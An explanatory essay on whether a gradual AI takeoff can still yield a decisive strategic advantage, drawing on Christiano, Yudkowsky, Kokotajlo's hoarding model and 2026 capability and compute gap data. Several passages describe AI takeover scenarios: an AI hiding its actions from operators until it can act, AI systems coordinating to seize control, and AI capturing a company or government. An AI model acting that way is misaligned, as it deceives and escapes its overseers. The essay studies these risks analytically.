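# Whether a gradual AI takeoff still ends in one decisive juncture

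## What a gradual takeoff is, and why it seemed to rule out a decisive moment

People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a single moment will settle who, or what, controls the future. One camp thinks it will, because they expect one laboratory or system to leap far ahead of the rest. Another camp expects AI to improve gradually, with many developers close behind one another. This second camp has tended to conclude that no single moment will matter so much, because power will stay spread out and people will have time to correct their mistakes. That conclusion may not follow, even if AI does improve gradually.

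A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the period in which it transforms the economy. Using the word for both causes confusion. A takeoff is *gradual*, even if it is fast, when it contains no large jumps, so that slightly weaker systems have already changed the world before stronger ones arrive.

A *juncture* is a period in which choices can fix arrangements that are hard to change afterwards. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses several candidates, such as when people set the rules on who gets the newly valuable resources of outer space and what rights digital beings have. A juncture is *decisive* if its outcome settles long-run control of the world and nobody can undo it. Many junctures are not decisive, since even a bad treaty on space resources that is very hard to reopen might leave control of the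 world unsettled. *Lock-in* is a state in which values, rulers or institutions persist for a very long time because nothing can dislodge them.

The best-known term in the debate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA). *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), which summarises the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a DSA as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder of a DSA could set up a *singleton*, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

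Last, the *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can prevent an outcome, even if the outcome itself comes later. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, applied the idea to AI. The date to worry about, on his account, is the day on which people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much, and that day could come years before the economy booms or anyone deploys a superhuman system. (He doubts that it will literally be a day. More likely influence drains away over some stretch of time.)

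### Smooth, slow and shared

"Slow takeoff" became the usual name for the gradualist view, but it is a bad one. The post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, take less calendar time than a jumpy one, because each generation of AI helps build the next from early on, not just near the end. This feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and so its own further improvement, is called an *intelligence explosion*, and gradualists can believe in one too.

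A commenter under the post gives an example in which training the first AI to transform anything takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations and training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about three times as many. If developers can increase their computing by that much in a year, the whole takeoff lasts a year, with no jump anywhere in it. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point with Mount Everest in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. No spot on its face is much higher than the spot a millimetre away, but the mountain is still too steep to ski down safely. He was writing about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

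So continuity, calendar speed, and the number of actors who share in the progress are separate matters. The world's best AI could improve smoothly while one firm owns it year after year, or while a dozen firms trade the lead every month. Grace notes that copies of a single AI could together outdo all of humanity and still give nobody a DSA, if the copies work for different owners and do not act as a unit.

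Gradualists conclude that power will be shared among many actors, but most of their evidence concerns how smoothly AI will progress. Much of the argument is about whether smooth progress would lead to shared power.

### Christiano's measure

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test. Takeoff counts as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of not quite 3% a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. The test therefore asks whether the world spends a few years at the middle speed before it reaches the extreme one. (The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise every growing economy would pass, because any four years that include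 the extreme year also contain a doubling.)

This is a decent proxy for smooth progress if developers sell what they build soon after building it. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gives reasons to think they might not. In a cold war between great powers, for example, much of the best AI might never go on sale. Even if developers do sell their best AI, output grows only after a lag, because firms have to design products, build factories and displace incumbents. There is also a lag between AI gaining the abilities that bring about a point of no return and that point arriving, and no one has shown that the two lags match.

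Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, estimates the economic lag as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. These are one person's guesses, but if they and Davidson's estimate of three years from 20% of jobs to all of them are roughly right, most of the takeoff happens inside laboratories before economic output changes much. AI could then improve without a single jump and still fail Christiano's test. For early warning, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, look instead at how much AI speeds up AI research, which they regard as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They note that the laboratories can track this far better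 than outsiders, who would have to infer it from indirect signs.

Kokotajlo also makes a weaker argument from history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity, so a point of no return had passed without showing up in world output. A commenter replied with country-level figures. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, while the world's had never averaged more than about 0.09% a year over the long periods before 1500. Someone watching the right country would have seen the point of no return coming. Kokotajlo conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought, but his argument from lags does not depend on it.

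The test also doesn't measure how growth is distributed, which matters more for the question of control. World output can double in four years because everyone is growing or because one country is.

### The leap and the slope

The older picture comes from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a danger to humanity. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive the way industry did, through many inventions by many people over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had something like a human-level AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would bring it to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years. Bostrom considered how the speed of takeoff would affect competing projects. Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the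 next one. That lead hardly matters if takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts a week, a project three months behind will not have started its own takeoff before the leader finishes.

Christiano later took Hanson's side, with a simpler argument. Anyone who can build something astonishing this year could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, which would still have been pretty astonishing. He concluded that the world will already have many strong systems and be in upheaval before the strongest arrive. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander's account of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

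In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky granted that the slightly worse version would exist but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but produced far less power. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to lie low, whereas one that can hide all of it has a reason to act. Regulators can also keep a useful but imperfect AI off the market for years, so its usefulness never shows up in economic output. Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth of around 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies.

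Another example was the chimpanzee, which has most of the machinery of a human brain but has made no progress toward reaching the Moon. A small change in design seems to have had a huge effect. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimps for science or technology, so it could leave easy gains unused for millions of years. He said AI developers are selecting for usefulness and will take easy gains as soon as they can. Alexander found this convincing enough to put little weight on chimps, and it seems like the right reply to that example. But it doesn't address the example of the AI that hides. The threshold there comes from the AI's incentives, which can still shift abruptly even if developers improve its usefulness smoothly.

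The two men then looked for near-term predictions they disagreed on, but found few. Both expected trends to continue for a while. Years of steady progress are therefore weak evidence about whether it will stay steady to the end.

The disagreement mattered partly for practical reasons. If Yudkowsky was right, researchers had to solve the safety problem in advance, without comparable systems to learn from, and whoever built the first such AI would control what followed. If Christiano was right, researchers could test AI systems a little below human level, watch them go wrong and involve governments, and no one but a few very large players could steer the outcome alone.

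### The inference, step by step

Gradualists seldom write out their full argument, which includes a couple of steps they usually leave unstated. Parentheses show the mechanism that would make each of these steps fail.

1. AI ability grows without large jumps, so slightly weaker systems exist before stronger ones do. (Yudkowsky denies this, at least for the abilities that matter.)
2. Technology spreads to followers through trade, copying, leaks, theft and independent discovery, a process known as *diffusion*. The leader's rivals therefore always have systems nearly as good as the leader's. (This fails if a small lead compounds, for example because the leading country's economy outgrows all others.)
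3. A system nearly as good gives its owner nearly as much power. (This fails if, as Kokotajlo argues, a short lead in a very fast period is worth decades of ordinary progress.)
4. Rivals with nearly as much power can combine and outweigh the leader. (This fails if alliances do not form or do not hold. Conversely, nuclear deterrence or sabotage might restrain a leader even after its rivals have fallen behind.)
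5. So nobody gains a DSA.
6. So no single juncture settles long-run control. (This does not follow if many AI systems could take control together, or if the rivals strike a bargain that nobody can later reopen. People could also lose control with no decisive moment at all, in which case the step is true and no comfort.)

Christiano quantified part of this argument in a guest note to Grace's summary. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group usually sells or leases its technology, because wider deployment makes it more valuable. In wartime the incentive to share is weaker, but allies still pool what they know until at most a handful of factions are left. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise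 in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and added in the comments that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

The sum depends heavily on the billion. A project that starts with a hundred billion dollars needs a hundredth of the multiple, and by 2021 Christiano was himself discussing a world in which investors put hundreds of billions or even trillions into AI before superintelligence. Gradual growth makes the leading projects enormous before the dangerous period begins. (It makes their closest rivals enormous too, so this helps the leader against the world at large more than against the runner-up.)

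Nearly equal systems would also not necessarily have nearly equal power. In 2016, Sotala pointed out in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* that a sudden leap to superintelligence would be enough for a DSA but is not necessary. An AI needs a means of attack that beats the available defences and the ability to keep itself running afterwards. Where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered diseases, a fairly small edge in one skill could be enough.

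### Three things a decisive juncture could be

Most people who deny that there will be a decisive juncture are thinking of a single government, company or AI with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Steps 1 to 5 are about this case.

But AI systems might also become able to take control collectively. One commenter on the "slow takeoff" post watches for the first time that a set of AI systems "are coordinating together and could take over the world if they wanted to". No system in the set would need to be far ahead of the others, and their owners could be bitter rivals. The timing would depend on both the AI systems and how well human institutions can fight back. The commenter notes that many people expect this never to happen.

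Or the world might pass a point of no return without anyone choosing it or winning, and quite possibly without anyone noticing. One of Kokotajlo's examples is AI built for persuasion, which could damage public reasoning so badly that societies can no longer handle the problem of AI safety.

An actor can also hold a DSA without using it. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the world. It is still unclear whether it could have succeeded. Commenters on Grace's summary disagreed, and one observed that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use a DSA, partly because human groups tend to be more averse to risk. A government offered even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would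 probably decline, but an AI with different values might accept. If the holder does not use its advantage and rivals catch up, the advantage is lost and nothing has been settled. If AI systems were collectively able to take control, they would be less likely to lose that ability, because they would keep getting stronger. People's safety would then depend on the systems continuing not to try.

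## How large a technological lead must be, and whether it can be kept

A project three months behind the leader is a close rival when technology changes slowly, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead of months could be worth decades once technology changes fast enough. He assumed Christiano's forecast at the time, a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that a single AI project could still become able to take over the world. He put the chance of this at 30% or more.

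That is the chance of someone having a DSA, whether or not they use it. Kokotajlo did not much expect a group of people to conquer the world, but he worried that an AI with bad goals might do it from inside the leading project. He also hoped that a project with a well-behaved AI would hold back and use its advantage for something like helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

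### Thirty years of industrial progress

The argument starts from chess ratings. In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A player who is D points ahead should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, so a 400-point gap means winning about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo rated countries in the same way by their ability to win wars. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined. (The formula turns that into roughly a 15% chance of an Axis victory.)

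Ratings can also compare countries from different periods. He suggested that the whole of 1939 Germany, sent back to 1910, would be about 400 points above the entire world. His general claim is that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have taken over the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were obsolete themselves a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he means roughly that one ship of the new type could beat all the old ones together. He thinks fighter planes built 30 years apart would be just as badly matched. He also thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not been in the way.

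One of several objections from commenters was that the German army of 1939 depended on trade that did not exist in 1910. The Soviet Union sold Germany raw materials until 1941, and Tsarist Russia could not have supplied the same goods. European industry in 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel either, so the tanks would have advanced quickly and then run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, and could then have relied on captured industry. The commenter answered that Germany lacked the stocks to get that far, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

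The objection weakens the time-travel story more than it weakens the conclusion, because a country that pulls ahead in its own time still has its suppliers. But it needs them to keep selling, so an AI project that depends on a handful of foreign chip factories is in a worse position than one would expect from its software.

The same commenter gave the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real example of a roughly 30-year gap, since most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the war with the Soviet Union that ended in 1989. The United States still failed politically, and a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would take more than winning battles.

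Another reader drew a different lesson from the battleships. A new design made every old fleet obsolete, including the inventing country's own. Every country with good enough shipyards then switched to the new type, and the race started again. If this is right, a better design put a country ahead for only a few years, and staying ahead depended on its capacity to build.

Kokotajlo also based his 30-year figure on great powers, which already make up a good fraction of the world. But a project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's income and population when he landed, and ruled it three years later. He accepted, though, that the required lead must depend on size. He thought the Estonia of 2020 could probably take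 over the world of 1920, and was less sure about the world of 1970. So 30 years is at best a figure for great powers, and nobody in the exchange gave one for companies.

From here the inference is a division. If a 30-year lead was decisive in the industrial era and everything now happens 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should do. If everything happens 100 times faster, 0.3 years should do, which is less than four months. ("Everything" has to include factories. If research speeds up a hundredfold but building weapons speeds up only fivefold, a four-month lead in research gives its owner very few extra weapons.)

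### How one project could get that far ahead

Kokotajlo built a toy model to show that one project can pull further ahead of its rivals without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which many people assume it would have to do. In the model, each project discovers innovations at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard each one. It can use everything public plus whatever it has hoarded. The project with the biggest hoard can therefore use more innovations than any other single project, even though the others together discover far more. If having more innovations also helps a project find new ones faster, as it would in an intelligence explosion, the gap between the leader and the runner-up keeps widening.

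Hoarded technology can escape through leaks, spies, or products that rivals can copy. Kokotajlo claimed that even if research sped up 10 to 100 times, leaks and spying would not speed up as much, because the same kinds of people would still be working in the same kinds of companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. Kokotajlo wasn't confident in his claim, since new AI tools might help either the spies or the people trying to stop them. One commenter added that a rival who stole the leader's code might take longer to learn to use it well than the lead would last. Another doubted this, arguing that learning how stolen code works would also speed up.

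England's early industrial technology is one awkward historical case for the model. The country passed laws to keep the technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past the customs officers. Kokotajlo replies that secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from one AI project, and that an AI project has to keep its secrets for only a few years.

It also has to pay its bills without giving its methods away. In 2019 Kokotajlo could point to the AI company DeepMind, which had never made a profit and was losing something like a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money. Christiano thought this would stop working in a boom. Projects that sell their technology can reinvest the proceeds, and if the economy is growing fast enough, a backer who can afford the leading project this year will be a relative pauper three years later. Kokotajlo granted some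 of this and suggested that a government could get round it by taxing the boom and spending the revenue on a secret project. A commenter had a simpler way out, which is to sell the use of the technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. The leading AI companies now do roughly that when they sell access to models whose inner parameters they keep to themselves. (It is not watertight. Rivals can train their own models on the answers.)

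In Kokotajlo's hypothetical scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, which means they keep absorbing public research but stop contributing to it. The front-runner starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut that lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He equates six months at that point with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which would require a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. At the 10 to 100 times he had assumed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches his threshold of 30 years.

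### The mistake

Kokotajlo later criticised his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead. An *idea lead* is the number of useful discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. A *clock-time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. When everyone speeds up, the same idea lead takes less time to close. By his account, none of the post's critics caught this mistake, though many of them attacked the same step of the argument.

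Suppose the follower gains 30 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 90 that the follower lacks, which puts the leader 3 years ahead. Suppose also that a lead of 30 years, or 900 ideas at this pace, would be decisive. If research then speeds up tenfold for everyone, the follower gains 300 ideas a year and can close the 90-idea gap in 0.3 years. The decisive lead also shrinks from 30 years to 3, which is still 900 ideas at the new pace. The leader therefore still has a tenth of the ideas it needs for a decisive lead.

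Faster progress alone therefore does not bring a project closer to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). It shrinks the lead the project needs, but it also shrinks the lead the project has, and the 2019 post left out this second effect. To gain a DSA, the project must also increase its hoard, in this case tenfold.

If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the gap in ideas between leader and follower grows. In the model, a project's pace is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, so both projects' stocks of ideas grow at the same percentage rate. By the time both are working ten times faster, the gap has grown tenfold, from 90 ideas to 900. The lead is still 3 years, but that is now enough. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds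 behind.

Real projects rely largely on what other people publish, so he also considers a leader that makes only 10% of its discoveries in-house and gets the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars and providing 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a 3-year lead through a gradual takeoff then becomes almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

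The same example can give a rough idea of how hard this is. Suppose the follower relies entirely on public research and nothing leaks. A leader with a 10% in-house share gets one idea of its own for every nine public ones, so adding the missing 810 ideas to its private stock takes as long as it takes for 7,290 public ideas to appear. At the old pace of 30 a year, that is 243 years. To fit this into a three-year takeoff, research would have to run 81 times faster than before. With an in-house share of 30%, the wait at the old pace is only 63 years, and research would have to run 21 times faster. Both speed-ups fall within Christiano's range of 10 to 100, though 81 is near the top.

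So a takeoff with enough progress can still produce a decisive hoard, even for a leader that does a modest share of the work. Leaks could prevent this. If the leader adds 300 private ideas a year and a third of its hoard leaks each year, the hoard levels off at 900. If half leaks each year, it levels off at 600 and never becomes decisive, however long the takeoff lasts. If leaks speed up as much as research does, the hoard levels off at the same size as before. After the correction, Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends much more than it did on his claim that spying will not keep pace with research.

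### What he still defends

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in a takeoff of the kind Christiano described, and that leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. But he has given up the claim that a project has a reasonable chance of holding such a lead for several years. In the discussion below the review, he wrote that his corrected argument comes close to the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is shared, the more strongly leads shrink on their own. He still thought a DSA was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying would lag behind the technology.

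The part of the argument that Kokotajlo kept also has a weakness, because he simply assumed that the required lead in clock time shrinks as progress speeds up. When a reader asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas and not on clock time, Kokotajlo said maybe, and called his model "janky". He thought it would be good confirmation if somebody could show from historical data that the number of years needed had fallen in step with the rising number of ideas per year. Until someone does, the figure of 0.3 to 3 years rests on analogies with battleships and empires.

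His remaining argument for a company's DSA is that progress could be very uneven and concentrated, even in a takeoff lasting several years. He thought one corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough. The calculations above roughly support this, provided the takeoff is fast, the other 70% becomes public, and the corporation keeps its secrets.

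According to the review, Christiano also conceded, to Kokotajlo's surprise, that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease, and that this would tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated. He doubted that anything as small as a company could do it. He had argued that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states.

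Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictured a corporation capturing the American government, rather than fighting it, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, "and maybe some skullduggery", most likely after the corporation's own AI systems had captured it. If that can happen, a state's lead can become a company's lead, or an AI's. The two men would then disagree mainly about how easily insiders can take over a government, which the hoarding model does not cover.

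### How large the leads are in late 2026

When Kokotajlo wrote, nobody regularly measured the gap between AI developers, but several groups do now. One of them, Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The leading companies are close together. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI has measured another gap in both points and time, and found that 8 points corresponded to about four months. At that rate, Google was roughly six weeks behind in October, and the new Anthropic model was about two and a half months ahead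 of the previous record.

Even that lead may not extend to every skill, and whoever is first overall could still be second in the skill that turns out to matter. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics when it came out but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

The gap that gets the most attention is between closed models, which companies sell access to, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It is a decent measure of how long an ability takes to become available to everybody. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the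 best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were between two and six months behind when they came out.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier that year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a gap of four to seven months on the institute's own tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An AI company can also lose its own lead. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. About five months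 later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Chinese open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind.

Compare this with what Kokotajlo's argument requires. Three months is 0.25 years, just short of the bottom of his range, and it would be nearly enough if the world were already moving 100 times faster than in the industrial era and the lead stayed at three months. But his correction applies. If research sped up tenfold and the leader's hoard didn't grow, the 93-day gap would become a 9-day gap, when the leader needed 3 years. Thirty years is about 118 times as long as 93 days, so on the most direct reading the hoard would have to become 118 times larger. (AI research probably moves a good deal faster already than industrial technology did. If it is ten times faster, a decisive lead today would be 3 years,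 and the hoard would have to grow about twelvefold.)

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, an advocate of open-source software, uses data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task an AI can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so that ratio is equivalent to a lag of 4.4 months. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months and the ratio stayed at 1.74, the lag would halve to 2.2 months even though the relative gap in task length had not narrowed.

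The gap between open and closed models has not shrunk in this way so far. Epoch AI put it at an average of three months, or 7 index points, in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. That change is too small to rely on, but there is no sign that leads are shrinking as AI progress speeds up. There is also no sign of the tenfold growth that a decisive hoard would need.

### Leads in computing power

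Computing power gives a very different picture, at least between the United States and China. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has landed in the United States and about 10% in China. New capacity has been doubling every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would need a little over two years to reach the American level of today. (Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad, which this leaves out.)

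The largest single sites are even further apart. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that a data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the Chinese site's capacity as equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. A shortage of chips is behind this gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips Huawei produces have roughly a twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful.

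Hardware also leaks, but smuggling transfers only the chips that are moved, whereas copying an idea gives both sides all of it. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is nearly half of what the Inner Mongolian site has cost, but far too little to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory (the component it is shortest of) as China will make for it in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

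The United States seems to lead China by about two years in computing power but only about three months in released models. The simplest explanation for the smaller gap in models is that Chinese developers get most of their ideas from the same public research as everyone else, and they have needed far less hardware than the Americans to build models nearly as good.

Whether that continues depends on what developers use hardware for. As long as they mostly need it to train a model, a follower can get by with less by copying what works. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the side with seven times the computing power can run roughly seven times as many researchers, and its share of new discoveries goes up. An American lead could then start to look like the 30% case, or better. A two-year lead is also within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, while the gaps between leading companies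 all fall outside it. But this lead belongs to a country rather than to any one company, so it fits what Christiano conceded better than what he denied.

### What benchmark gaps do not measure

The measured gaps between models probably understate the real ones, because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests that anyone can look up. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on those whose questions are secret. The longer figure is likely nearer the truth, since secret tests are harder to prepare for.

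The gap between closed and open-weight models may be even wider on real work. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those (Mantell and Stewart). A later round included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard expected of an employee. A lead of a few index points may therefore matter a great deal if only one of the two models meets a job's requirements, but little if neither does.

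An index score also doesn't measure how many ideas a company has. Two companies can reach the same score when one knows five tricks that the other lacks but has spent less on computing. The score doesn't measure how many copies of a model its owner can afford to run, or whether the owner could turn a better model into military or political power, which is the subject of Kokotajlo's whole argument.

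The most serious omission is companies' unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached any of these scores earlier with such models. Sometimes the delay is short, as when Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before the public got it. But *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008. At least one company has therefore had a model strong enough to settle an old open problem while outsiders could not test it. Outsiders cannot work out from a benchmark table how far such models are ahead of the released ones, in months or in index points.

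In the hoarding model, this number matters most because rivals, by definition, cannot use hoarded ideas. A leader that "went quiet" would stop releasing its best systems, so its public scores would level off. The published gaps would then make its rivals seem to be catching up.

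## Whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

Davidson argued in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country with a large lead in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) just by growing until it produced more than 99% of world output. It could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. He calls the idea speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

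Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so a country's size doesn't affect its percentage growth rate. American output is about eight times British output, and if both grow at 3% a year, it will still be about eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country could then spend its output on building more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on building still more. Growth would become *superexponential*, meaning the percentage rate itself would rise over time. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not.

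### A lead that widens by itself

Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Take two economies with outputs of 60 and 40, and let k be 1/600 per year. The larger initially grows at 10% a year and the smaller at 6.7%. Neither economy's output ever jumps, but after 9 years their outputs are 600 and 100, and the larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to about 86%. After 9.9 years the outputs are 6,000 and about 118, and the share is about 98%.

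The smaller economy also stays exactly five years behind. It reaches 60 in year 5 and would reach 600 in year 14. As with Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway ramp, the lead in time stays constant while the gap grows.

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 10, but this is an artefact of the formula and the argument doesn't depend on it. Davidson notes that if one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3%, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path and growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead becomes seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or over 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

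Growth has to level off eventually, and the follower then catches up, which would take five years in the example. To stay dominant, a leader would have to use its advantage before then, perhaps by claiming most of the resources in space.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow together, so the relevant comparison is between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the other 75% would outgrow it. It couldn't easily negotiate a way to avoid this, because its share would shrink if the talks failed. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

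He thinks the leading country in AI might outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would be a little over 70%. The same calculation takes China from about 20% to two thirds. This is weak evidence, since Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far below half of world output. Applying the same multiple to a country that already has a quarter of the world economy also assumes that its size won't limit its relative growth.

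A bloc could also start with a majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, or 49% without Australia, the smallest member at 1.5%. Any member could therefore threaten to end the majority by leaving, at least until AI had increased the others' share.

No country is self-sufficient. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and if trade stopped, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would then keep that share and could still outgrow the others.

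The leader might accept this because, in Davidson's equation, a later break delays takeoff much less. Cutting both economies to a third makes everything afterwards take three times as long. A break at the start of the example delays the larger economy's takeoff by 20 years, but a break in year 9 delays it by only two years, and one at 9.9 years by about ten weeks. Davidson finds gradual decoupling especially plausible, though he also thinks the leader might use the threat of a break to win a trade deal that lets it pull ahead.

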